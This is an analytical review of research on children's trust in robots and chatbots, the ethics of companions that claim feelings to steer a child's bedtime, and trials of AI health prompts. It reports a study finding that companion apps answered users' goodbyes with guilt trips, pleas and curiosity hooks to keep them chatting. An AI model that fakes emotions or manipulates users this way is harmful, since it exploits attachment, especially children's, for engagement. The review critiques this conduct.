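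Six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did. Four-year-olds may have favoured the assistant partly because many of them had little experience of teachers. Other evidence suggests that children's trust in machines can grow with age. *Who will you imitate*, a paper about an imitation game for robots and children aged 9 to 13, cites research in which three-year-olds were more inclined to trust a person than a robot, while seven-year-olds tended to do the opposite.

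### Robots that think and robots that feel

A company can present the same machine to children as clever, as affectionate or as a mere device. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested whether such descriptions matter, in three studies with 287 American children aged six to nine. They showed the children pictures of robots identical except for colour, and described one as able to think, remember and make choices, another as able to feel happy, sad or loving, a third as able to feel hungry, tired or in pain, and a fourth as unable to do any of these things.

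The table gives the average ratings from the second study, in which 96 children used a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| The robot can | Nice | Smart | Want to learn from it | Want to be its friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Feel emotions | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Feel hunger and pain | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Do none of these | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

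The children thought the robot with emotions was nicer, but that the thinking robot was smarter and better to learn from. They were about equally willing to be friends with either. Children began to make these distinctions clearly between the ages of seven and eight.

In the third study, 48 children heard two robots give different names to an unfamiliar object and said which name they believed. From about age seven and a half, they believed the thinking robot more often than the one with emotions. Another 48 children imagined giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's example to follow. They showed no clear preference for either robot at any age. So although the robot with emotions seemed nicer, the children were no more likely to believe it or copy it.

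This is mildly reassuring about companions that claim to have feelings, but the children only looked at pictures and didn't donate anything themselves. The experimenter never said how many stickers either robot had donated, so the children were choosing between robots more than between amounts. The robots in the pictures also couldn't ask the children for anything. A companion that tells Mia "I'll be sad if you stay up" can influence her if she cares how it feels, even if she doesn't think it is clever.

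### A chatbot that says it cares

Older children can read a chatbot's replies themselves, and the wording may affect how close they feel to the chatbot. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared a relational style, in which the chatbot speaks as a caring friend, with what they call a transparent style, in which it is polite and supportive but makes clear that it has no feelings.

The team recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 online. Everyone read two conversations, each under 200 words, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot says, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent one says that AI "doesn't experience feelings" and that many students feel left out in such situations. Both encourage the student to speak to the group again. The adolescents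 gave each chatbot these average ratings out of five:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues report that adolescents trusted the relational chatbot more, and describe the two chatbots as "similarly helpful" because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the one in trust, which was significant in a model that adjusted for different factors. The study therefore does not show that a chatbot can be open about what it is without becoming less helpful. The trust result is also less secure than the others, because when the team adjusted further for the adolescents' AI use and mental health diagnoses, it listed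 closeness, human-likeness and likeability, but not trust, as the effects that held up. The strongest finding is that caring language makes adolescents feel closer to a chatbot.

Most adolescents preferred the relational style, and so did a smaller majority of parents. Among those who expressed a view, 67% of adolescents chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one, and 19% liked both equally. The figures for parents were 53%, 29% and 18%. The adolescent percentages exclude another 27 who did not want to talk to either chatbot. The paper is inconsistent about whether parents were choosing for their child or for themselves, which makes the gap between the two groups harder to interpret.

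Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. They also reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles, but not clearly worse than those of the transparent group. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

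In a study by Kim and colleagues, adolescents who preferred a relational chatbot scored 51 for anxiety on a scale where 50 is average for young people, while those who preferred a transparent one scored 45. The first group was about as anxious as other adolescents, and the second, which had only about 35 members, was less anxious than average. Kim and colleagues' description of adolescents drawn to relational chatbots as socially and emotionally vulnerable therefore seems too strong. Still, the pattern fits other research they cite, in which high-school students who turned to chatbots for social support were lonelier than students who did not use them. Neither result shows whether lonely adolescents seek out such chatbots or become lonelier by using them.

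The adolescents read someone else's conversation, so they had no time to become attached to the chatbot. Kim and colleagues mention a study in which people who had used a chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with a relational one than with a plainer one. A child who talks to a companion every night for a year might become much more attached or get bored.

The two conversations differed in tone as well as honesty. The relational chatbot calls the student "super brave", while the transparent one cites research and refers to itself as "it". The experiment did not include a chatbot that was both warm and honest, which might say, "I'm a computer program, so I can't feel hurt for you, but being ignored is horrible. What happened?" Adolescents might like that chatbot as much as the relational one.

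### Arguing with a robot

*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) tested a robot that could argue with students who disagreed with it. The 40 Swedish high-school students, whose average age was 17.7, each sat opposite a robot with an animated face and judged whether eight statements about electric circuits were true. After the student chose an answer, the robot gave its own with four arguments, and the student then made a final choice. The robot was deliberately wrong about two of the easier statements.

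Students disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. They switched in 83 of the 94 cases where the robot was right (88%) and in 34 of the 45 where it was wrong (76%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The students had covered the topic in class, so they had some means of spotting a bad argument.

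Students were also more likely to change their minds when the robot seemed confident. The team varied how sure it seemed on four statements, and it was right about all of them. The confident robot spoke faster, nodded and used phrases such as "I'm convinced", while the hesitant one paused, tilted its head and said that it might be wrong. Students who disagreed at first came to agree with the confident robot 94% of the time and with the hesitant one 71% of the time. A health app could therefore reduce undue influence by sounding unsure when it is uncertain whether its advice suits a particular child.

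Students who used language models more often were more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. This is worrying if it means that experience with AI makes young people less critical of it. But the team compared more than twenty characteristics of the students, and with that many comparisons, one or two will often look important by chance.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), the same researchers put more pressure on students. They asked 22 students, with an average age of 16.5, to solve a geometry problem with a robot. All had shown that they knew how to reach the correct solution, in which one angle was twice the size of another. The robot insisted that the angle was four times the size. Three students gave in at once. The robot then gave the other 19 up to six arguments, such as that the angle looked four times as large. Eleven of them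 gave in and eight did not.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a machine that keeps trying to change what a young person does. It also shows why behaviour can be hard to interpret, since the eleven students who gave in during the debate may have come to believe the robot, or may have wanted to finish a maths exercise after school in the last week of term.

Neither experiment included students who heard the same arguments from a teacher or read them on paper, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the robot. The robots followed scripts, and in the geometry experiment a researcher chose each line from a prepared list. Most of the students were boys. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that adolescents may fall between young children, who tend to conform to robots, and adults, who have resisted them in many but not all experiments.

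### From giving an answer to going to bed

The table shows what the children did in each experiment and which kind of trust this comes closest to.

| Experiment | Ages | What they did | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | 7–9 | Named a line aloud after three robots | Going along with a group |
| Haber and colleagues | 4–6 | Chose whom to ask and whose explanation they liked | Preferring a source, and perhaps believing it |
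| Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi | 6–9 | Rated pictures, chose names for objects, imagined sharing | Liking, believing, and imagined copying |
| Kim and colleagues | 11–15 | Rated two written conversations | Liking and feeling close |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, 2025 | Average 17.7 | Changed answers about circuits | Believing or giving in |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues, 2026 | Average 16.5 | Changed an answer in geometry | Believing or giving in |

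None of these experiments tested whether a child would obey a prompt to sleep, eat or exercise. A child gives up nothing by agreeing with a robot about the length of a line, but Mia has to stop a game she is enjoying.

Experiments with human groups also show that children can agree with others in public without being convinced. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes one by Haun and Tomasello, in which young children conformed more when they answered aloud in front of others than when they pointed to an answer in private. In another, by Corriveau and Harris, children chose the same wrong line as a group of adults, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Plymouth gave their answers aloud in front of the robots, so they may not have believed the robots either. Mia could likewise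 tell her companion that she is going to bed and then read under the covers.

The closest evidence on health concerns the influence of other children, not machines. *Using Remote Peers' Influence to Promote Healthy Food Choices Among Preschoolers* (2019), which *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarises, tested 89 children aged three to six in Singapore. They tended to follow the healthier food choices of children who were not in the room. A talking toy that praised carrots might have a similar effect, but children might also discount its praise because toys don't eat.

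None of the children in the six experiments with machines talked with a language model. Each child took part in a single session, whereas Mia's companion talks to her every evening. To test whether it influences her bedtime, researchers could have the companion give some children a reminder, have a parent give others the same reminder, and give a third group a plain alarm. They would then need to record when the children fell asleep over several weeks and ask them why they had gone to bed.

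## How a digital companion's persuasion differs from an adult's

Adults coax children all day long. A father offers Mia an extra chapter if she is in bed by nine, a teacher praises the children who remembered to wash their hands, and hardly anyone objects. A company that sells a companion app could build its defence on this:

1. A good parent or teacher may coax a child in a certain way.
2. Nothing morally relevant changes when a machine does the coaxing.
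3. So a machine may coax a child in that way too.

This parity argument deserves a serious answer, because people often condemn in software what they would forgive in a grandmother. It assumes that nothing relevant changes when a tablet does the coaxing instead of a father. A difference between them is relevant only if it removes something that made the father's coaxing acceptable, and that depends on the method he used. When he tells Mia that she will be less tired tomorrow if she stops playing, his words are acceptable because they are true and give her a good reason to stop. They are just as true on a screen, so the parity argument holds for honest reasons and plain reminders. It is harder to defend when a message persuades because of who is speaking.

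### One sentence from four speakers

"I'll be sad if you stay up" is a message of that kind. Suppose Mia's father says it and means it. He has to wake her at seven, and he hates seeing her struggle through the day. His sadness is evidence that staying up is bad for her, since he knows her well and wouldn't be sad about a harmless late night. It is also a reason in itself to go to bed, because people who love each other should take some account of each other's feelings. Mia can look at his face to see whether he is serious, tell him he is being unfair, and make up with him at breakfast. He shouldn't say it often, though, because a ten-year-old who hears it every night may come to feel responsible for her father's moods.

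Mia's teacher could say the same thing the day before a school trip. She might well be sincere, and she has seen what Mia is like after a late night. But a teacher has little authority over Mia's bedtime, and she could say "You'll enjoy the trip more if you've slept" without mentioning her own feelings.

A bear in a picture book could also say it is sad when children stay up late. The bear feels nothing, but its line is the same for every child, and the book can't detect who stayed up. Mia's father can read the page beforehand, and if she asks whether the bear is really sad, he is there to tell her.

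The companion has no more feelings than the bear, but it uses Mia's name, talks about tonight, and can mention tomorrow that she stayed up. Unlike her father's sadness, the companion's claim to be sad gives her no evidence that a late night would hurt her and no reason to avoid one, because the app would produce the sentence at ten to nine whether or not it would. Some philosophers think that an AI system could one day have feelings, but even then this message would be a bedtime prompt, not a report of how the system felt.

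An adult's disappointment also gets its meaning from a relationship. Mia's father sat up with her when she was ill, he will still be her father tomorrow, and an argument at bedtime spoils his evening as well as hers. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people see chatbots' grasp of human values, points out that human relationships leave both sides vulnerable, which makes them accountable to each other, whereas the AI "risks nothing in the exchange". If Mia has talked to the companion every night for a year, her attachment to it may well be real. That attachment gives the company stronger duties toward her, but it doesn't give her any duties toward the software.

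Knowing that a companion isn't sentient may not protect a child from its persuasion. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew that the creature wasn't sentient but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said that such objects push our "evolutionary buttons". Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School similarly traces people's bonds with AI companions to the psychological systems for giving and receiving care, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. A companion that says it will be sad appeals to a child's urge to take care of it.

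### Pretence that a child recognises

Perhaps Mia knows that the sadness is pretend. The philosopher Kendall Walton compared fiction to children's games of make-believe, in which a cup can be a stethoscope because the players treat it as one. A film about snakes can frighten people who don't believe there is a snake in the room. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) applied this idea to conversations with machines. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar view and mentions a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend and said, "I don't actually believe he's real."

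*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) gives the example of John and a girl called Anne, who make up a story in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, is a friend. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) define deception as deliberately changing someone's beliefs toward something known to be untrue. By that definition, nobody deceives Anne, just as nobody deceives a three-year-old who knows that the "aeroplane" is a spoonful of peas.

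It isn't wrong in itself for a machine to simulate feelings. A toy dragon that whimpers about its dirty teeth and cheers up when a four-year-old brushes them could be a good way to teach brushing, if the child knows it is a game.

But pretence can put pressure on someone without deceiving them. Walton's viewer does feel something during the film, and Mia may feel something like guilt about a friend she knows is imaginary. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, consider what people imagine artificial agents do when nobody is looking. A child might imagine her companion sitting alone in the dark all night. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, argue that treating these conversations as make-believe does not resolve the ethical concerns, and this seems right.

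According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, Tom Roberts, one of the philosophers who developed the make-believe view, observes that people have few qualms about switching a chatbot off or wiping its memory because they know little is at stake. If Mia felt the same way, "I'll be sad" would do her no harm, but it wouldn't get her to bed either. The message works only if the sadness matters to her, either because she half believes in it or because even pretend sadness upsets her.

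One way to find out whether a companion is open about pretending is to ask it. If Mia says "Will you really be sad?", an honest companion should answer "No, I'm a computer program and I was pretending", and then stop bringing up its feelings at bedtime. A notice elsewhere on the screen is no substitute for that answer. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people can form close emotional bonds with a chatbot even when they know what it is, and cites evidence that labels telling them so may deepen their trust.

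Companies also have a reason to keep the game ambiguous. John gains nothing if Anne forgets that they are playing, but a company may gain a more loyal customer if a user does. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) uses the term "strategic pretence" for suggesting that a chatbot is conscious to attract users, while being ready to withdraw the claim at once. Character.AI now warns users that its characters' words are made up. But a report by a university law clinic, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, and the European consumer organisation BEUC notes that the company once advertised "AI that feels alive", and that Replika's maker sells it as the "AI companion who cares".

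Babel and colleagues sort machines by how much humanity they claim:

- **Level 0:** the machine makes no humanlike claims, like an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner.
- **Level 1:** it looks or talks like a person but reminds users that it is a machine.
- **Level 2:** it speaks as "I" and seems to have aims of its own, without correcting that impression.
- **Level 3:** it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

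"I'll be sad if you stay up" belongs at level 3, which Babel and colleagues would allow only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide or persuading someone to keep taking medicine during chemotherapy. Bedtime is far less serious. They suggest level 2 might suit a children's learning tool that says "I learn so much when you read to me!", but they worry about a "Santa Claus AI", because someone has to decide when and how to tell the child the truth. Parents usually decide this for Santa Claus, but a child might first learn the truth about a companion when the company closes the service.

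### Stamina, memory and scale

Mia's father has to climb the stairs each time he wants to nag her. By the third trip he is tired, so he either gives in or insists. The effort limits how much he nags and shows Mia that he thinks the matter is important. An app can send its fortieth reminder with no more effort than its first. Designers can easily address this difference by limiting the app to two reminders and then leaving the matter to her father.

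Parents also remember what works, so memory is less of a difference than it seems. A father who notices that Mia stops arguing when he looks hurt may start looking hurt more often. But because he is in the room, he can also see if she goes to bed upset, while an app that records only whether the tablet is off cannot. Kühler compares a health app to a friend you have allowed to influence your everyday decisions. You could still object if the friend hid a good option from you because they thought it wouldn't help you. Similarly, Mia's father can allow an app to send bedtime reminders without allowing it to hide good options.

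A digital companion also differs from an adult in how many children it can reach. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses the fear that AI influence could be overpowering, yet cheap and easy to deploy widely. The experiments with children fall well short of showing overpowering influence, but it is clearly cheap to deploy. If a nightly plea left one child in a thousand with lasting anxiety, a father who used it would probably never find out, because his own child would probably be fine. A company whose app used the same plea on two million children should expect to harm 2,000 of them.

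Scale does not make the plea any worse for Mia, whose own risk is the same in both cases, but it changes what the company can know and therefore what it ought to do. No parent could detect a one-in-a-thousand effect, but a company could look for it by comparing large groups of children, and it would have no excuse for not looking. Scale also makes upbringing more uniform. In a class of thirty, some parents coax with jokes and others rely on rules, but if every family used the same app, all thirty children would get used to giving in to the same kind of appeal. But a company can remove a bad message from every tablet in an afternoon, which is far faster than anyone could change a bad habit shared by thousands of fathers.

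### Where a companion does better

A tired parent may shout at a child or mock her for crying over a game. A digital companion doesn't get tired or lose its temper. It can explain for the fifteenth time why teeth need brushing without sighing, and it never has to compare her with a better-behaved cousin. This advantage depends on the designers, who can still build shaming into an app. If they leave it out, the app will avoid shaming more consistently than most parents can.

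A company can also keep a record of every message, so an auditor could count how often the companion mentioned its feelings in March. Mia's father may not remember what he said to her on Tuesday. Disputes about what someone said to a child are usually hard to settle, and a record makes them much easier to resolve.

Some children may find it easier to ask a machine than an adult about wetting the bed, starting periods or smelling bad after football. The SciencesPo and BEUC report cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in which 37% of teenagers said they or someone they knew had turned to an AI companion for medical advice. The survey figure does not show that embarrassment was the reason. Still, a child who would otherwise ask nobody is better off with a sound answer and help deciding how to raise the subject with a parent or doctor.

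The last two advantages conflict. Mia may ask the companion an embarrassing question because she thinks nobody else will see it, but her father could read it in the record that makes the app easy to check.

### Divided loyalty and blame

Companion companies often gain from longer conversations. Adults have mixed motives too, since Mia's father likes a quiet evening and teachers and doctors work for money, but a teacher does not earn more by keeping Mia talking after class. Browning, a retired Texas judge, adds in the law journal article *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026) that developers also use conversations with companions to improve their products. An app may ask probing questions partly to keep the chat going. Krook considers the risk of manipulation particularly high when a person wants emotional support from a system meant to maximise profits.

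Mia is also better at reading her father's motives than a company's. *AI and My Values* observes that people have long practice at noticing when someone wants affection, status or money. At ten, Mia can probably tell when her father mainly wants her out of the way. She can't tell from the companion's friendly voice whether the company earns its money from a monthly fee, advertising or the hours she spends talking.

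A company can be responsible for a message from its companion even when the software generated it and nobody chose it. The absence of anyone to blame is therefore a less clear difference between a companion and an adult.

Voinea and colleagues argue that an AI company is responsible for the broadly foreseeable harms of its chatbot, even if it cannot control every output. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. A novelist chooses every word, and readers cannot change the story. A game developer gives players some freedom but sets its limits and can release updates. An AI company has less control over the content than a game developer, because each user helps to create the conversation. But it decides on the chatbot's initial personality, can put topics off limits, and can monitor and change the product after release. Voinea and colleagues mainly discuss suicide and violence, but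 their reasoning also applies to a companion that makes children feel guilty, because that harm is easy to foresee.

The company can take the blame, but Mia still loses the kind of apology her father could give. If he makes her cry, he can feel sorry, apologise and be gentler the next night. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot cannot literally apologise, and doubts that treating its words as a make-believe apology would help. Somebody at the company could apologise, but it would be someone Mia has never met.

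### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A company's interests can conflict with a user's when the user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School study by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. The researchers held 200 conversations with each app, sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four replies. Two coders judged whether the app's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

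In the five general companion apps, 37% of replies (374 of 1,000) were manipulative. The paper's discussion overstates this as "nearly half". The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, gave no manipulative replies.

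The team then asked 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, to chat with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages for what they did next.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
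| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" reply worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, so some of the measured engagement was people trying to get away. More than half of those who replied to "I need you" did so politely, and some reassured the software before they left.

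In a later experiment, another 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 for "I need you", 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for "one more thing". A company that tracked only cancellations might drop "I need you", but it would have no reason to drop "one more thing", the more effective message.

None of these people were children, and the replies kept them talking, whereas Mia's app is supposed to get her to stop. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a plea would get a child to bed, but it does show which techniques a health prompt could use. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether designers planned the replies or the models learned them in training.

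The plea was the weakest of the five manipulative replies, and guilt did not explain its effect. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship, which a 15-minute chat with a stranger does not provide. A plea such as "I'll be sad if you stay up" might affect Mia much more after a year of nightly conversations, but nobody has tested this.

Curiosity is easier to use well. The companion could say, "I've got something to tell you, but only once you're in bed." Mia's father does much the same when he stops reading at an exciting point and promises the rest tomorrow. The parity argument holds as long as the companion really has something worth telling her. It fails if the app invents a new secret every night, because then Mia goes to bed for something that doesn't exist.

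Adults have some defence against such hooks. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises newer results from the same research, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they sense that something is intended to manipulate them. A ten-year-old may be slower to suspect a companion she sees as a friend, so a company shouldn't rely on her to notice the manipulation.

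Flourish is only one app, so it can't prove that a focus on wellness prevents manipulation, but it shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. Mia's companion could say goodnight at nine and, if she asks for one more story, tell her to ask her father.

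## Whether AI prompts improve children's health

Mia's father uses the app because he expects it to help her sleep. If it doesn't, even a polite reminder interferes with her evening without benefiting her. Researchers have hardly tested whether AI prompts get children to sleep more. They have studied the effects on exercise and weight more, with mixed results.

### Trials of chatbots and apps

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Chatbot-Supported Interventions for Physical Activity and Obesity-Related Lifestyle Behaviors*, searched seven databases for studies of AI systems and chatbots meant to make children more active or prevent obesity. They found 14, including three randomised trials. Some did not test a programme. One was a survey, for example, and another described using ChatGPT to write lessons. The table shows five that had a comparison group.

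| Programme | Children | Compared with | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT exercise plans, carried out by parents | 26 with autism, average age about 14 | No ChatGPT plans | 4 weeks | Exercise score rose from 7 to 34, with almost no change in the comparison group |
| Exercise game that recognises movements | 24 adolescents with obesity | Another exercise game | 3 weeks | Players used more energy |
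| #LIFEGOALS app with activity tracker and chatbot | 279 aged 12–15 | No app | 12 weeks | More activity, less sitting, better sleep quality |
| PathMate2 chatbot with fewer clinic visits | 41 aged 10–18 with overweight or obesity | Standard clinic programme | 12 months | At 5.5 months, BMI adjusted for age and sex had fallen significantly only in the clinic group |
| Greenlight Plus text messages to parents | 900 infants | Clinic counselling alone | 24 months | 7.4% had obesity at age two, against 12.7% |

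Jiang and colleagues say that four of the eight studies with results on activity or fitness found significant improvements. But one of the four measured only whether young people felt more confident and motivated after talking to a chatbot, so three is a fairer count.

The largest improvement was in the study of children with autism, but it is also hard to interpret. Parents used ChatGPT's plans to run three 40-minute exercise sessions a week, so the exercise score probably reflected those sessions. A printed plan might have worked just as well.

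The PathMate2 result is a reason for caution about replacing people with chatbots. Children with and without the chatbot became stronger and more agile within a year, and those with it also lost some body fat. But only 31 children remained in the analysis, too few to tell which programme was better.

Greenlight Plus and #LIFEGOALS, the two largest trials, didn't use AI in the sense most people now mean. Greenlight Plus adjusted its messages by fixed rules, and *Adolescent Engagement With a Multicomponent mHealth Tool* describes the #LIFEGOALS chatbot as "rule-based (non–artificial intelligence)". We can't infer much from their results about what a language model would achieve by talking to a child every evening.

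Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) pooled results for older users in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of 31 randomised trials, mostly of people aged 15 to 39. Six of the trials measured health behaviour, and chatbots improved it by 0.11 standard deviations on average. This means the average chatbot user does better than about 54% of people without one, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. The behaviours included giving up cigarettes, mindfulness and coping with pain, so the figure is a poor guide to whether AI prompts will improve a ten-year-old's diet. In 17 of the 31 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out, and Feng and colleagues rated 25 trials at high risk of bias.

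There is even less evidence on sleep. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review that is not specific to children, found only two studies of sleep. One reported a 3% improvement in sleep quality after a week. The other found no significant effect after four weeks, and the proportion of people sleeping too little had risen by 6%.

### Of 100 children who meet a robot

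Two earlier studies tested whether robots could encourage healthy behaviour. Triantafyllidis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2022), in *A social robot-based platform for health behavior change*, took Cozmo, a small robot with animated eyes, to a school in Thessaloniki, Greece. Children aged 9 to 12 each spent about 20 minutes with it. The robot asked about their eating, exercise and part in family meals, and they answered by touching cubes. It rewarded good answers with a dance, a song or a fist bump. It might tell a girl who sometimes skipped breakfast that eating it every day would make her better at football, her favourite sport. The robot then gave each child three "missions" for the week.

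A week later, 30 children answered the same questions on paper. By their own account they had completed 72 of their 90 missions, or 80%. But 37 of those 72 only involved continuing something they already did, such as eating breakfast every day, while the other 35 involved a change.

Of the 30 children, 23 (77%) reported at least one improvement after a week. We can't tell how many would have improved without the robot, because the study had no comparison group, or whether any change lasted into a second week. The robot also concentrated on each child's worst answers, and a child who has an unusually bad week, or misremembers it, will probably give a better answer next time anyway. The children had also just learned which answers made the robot dance, which may have influenced what they reported.

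Greenlight Plus supports a firmer estimate. For every 100 children whose parents received the text messages, about five fewer had obesity at age two than with clinic counselling alone. Two years is a long time for a health programme to show a difference, and 86% of the families were still taking part. But the messages went only to the parents, so the best result in the table comes from helping adults look after a child and provides no evidence for steering the child directly.

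The second robot, GoBot, is a padded machine on wheels that plays sounds, flashes lights and blows bubbles. In *GoBot Go!*, Morales Mayoral, Helmi and colleagues (2024) brought eight children aged two and three to a laboratory once a week for eight weeks. In each session, the robot stood still for ten minutes, moved by remote control for five, and moved away from whatever was nearest for another five while a person set off the bubbles and lights.

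Overhead video showed that the children covered more ground when GoBot was moving away by itself than when it stood still. Ankle sensor data showed a similar pattern, but with no clear difference between any two of the conditions. The children didn't seem to lose interest over the two months, even though toddlers tire of toys quickly. However, the team measured nothing outside the laboratory, so children who moved more with GoBot might have moved less later in the day. The study also didn't test whether a parent with a ball would have worked as well.

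### What cafeterias have achieved

The 25 percent change that Carolyn could produce by moving the food was fictional. A 2020 meta-analysis by the marketing researchers Romain Cadario and Pierre Chandon combined 299 results from field experiments on healthy-eating nudges. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which they translate into about 124 fewer kilocalories a day. Making healthy food more convenient or changing portion sizes worked about three times as well as labels and similar information. Children responded about as much as adults.

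That is about twice the effect Feng and colleagues found for chatbots, but the comparison is loose because the two averages cover very different behaviours. Cadario and Chandon's figure also includes restaurants and shops, and may be too high. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a different collection of more than 200 papers on nudges of all kinds. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, they found little evidence of an average effect. Retractions have been a particular problem in research on school food. Brian Wansink, who helped found the Smarter Lunchrooms Movement in American schools, later had more than a dozen papers retracted, including one about putting Elmo stickers on apples.

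In a randomised trial in 14 American schools, published by Juliana Cohen and colleagues in 2015, some schools rearranged their cafeterias much as Carolyn did, some had a professional chef improve the recipes, and some did both. After several months, children in the rearranged cafeterias were more likely to put fruit and vegetables on their trays, but they didn't eat more of them unless the chef had also improved the food.

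### Meeting a goal without getting healthier

An app can measure the wrong thing, like a cafeteria that counts the carrots on children's trays instead of the carrots they eat. *Using AI Chatbot to Assist Students' Behavior Management for Obesity Prevention* (Tan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested a web app called ProudMe Tech with 172 pupils, mostly aged 12, at five middle schools in Louisiana. For eight weeks, the pupils set daily goals for activity, screen time, eating fruit and vegetables, and sleep. They recorded what they did, wrote a short reflection and received feedback from GPT-4.

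They met 63.8% of their goals, which sounds like a success. The table shows what they reported doing at the beginning and end.

| Behaviour per day | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 2.5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Sleep | 7.6 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Fruit and vegetables | 5.7 servings | 5.2 servings |
| Screen time | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours |

Only screen time improved. Fruit and vegetable consumption fell significantly, and the small changes in activity and sleep could easily be due to chance. Pupils could meet a goal by choosing one that matched what they already did, and the app would usually praise them for it. Of its messages, 60% were praise and 12% suggested doing something differently.

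Even the drop in screen time may have had little to do with the app. The study began in February and ended in mid-May, when the evenings were lighter and exams were approaching. The app was also part of a wider programme with health lessons and changes to the cafeteria. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the app's effect from these other influences.

Another study in the review by Jiang and colleagues shows how misleading results can be without a comparison group. Forty families used a support app for 150 days, and the children, who all had obesity, lost an average of 11 kilograms. But the children were also taking semaglutide, a powerful weight-loss drug, which is a much more likely explanation than the app.

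Mia's app could likewise show months of success while she still lies awake at night. To find out whether she is healthier, her father would have to check how long she sleeps and how tired she is the next day.

### When the prompts stop

Children often stop using health apps before anyone can tell whether a habit has formed. *A mobile healthy lifestyle intervention to promote mental health in adolescence* reports that 18% of the adolescents given the app in the #LIFEGOALS trial never used it. Another 30% had stopped by the second week of the twelve-week programme, leaving about 52% still using it. The pupils in Louisiana were supposed to use their app at least three days a week, or 24 times in eight weeks, but averaged about nine entries.

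A later version of ProudMe Tech showed that children's use of an app can depend heavily on adult help. *Integrating technology-assisted behavioral management into a summer obesity prevention intervention program* (Tan, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 14 children aged 11 to 14, who attended a two-week summer camp and then continued at home for six weeks. Another 12 took a weekly online coding class instead. The camp group made more than 250 entries in the first week, when a counsellor was helping them. At home they averaged about 56 a week in total, although their parents received reminders and advice.

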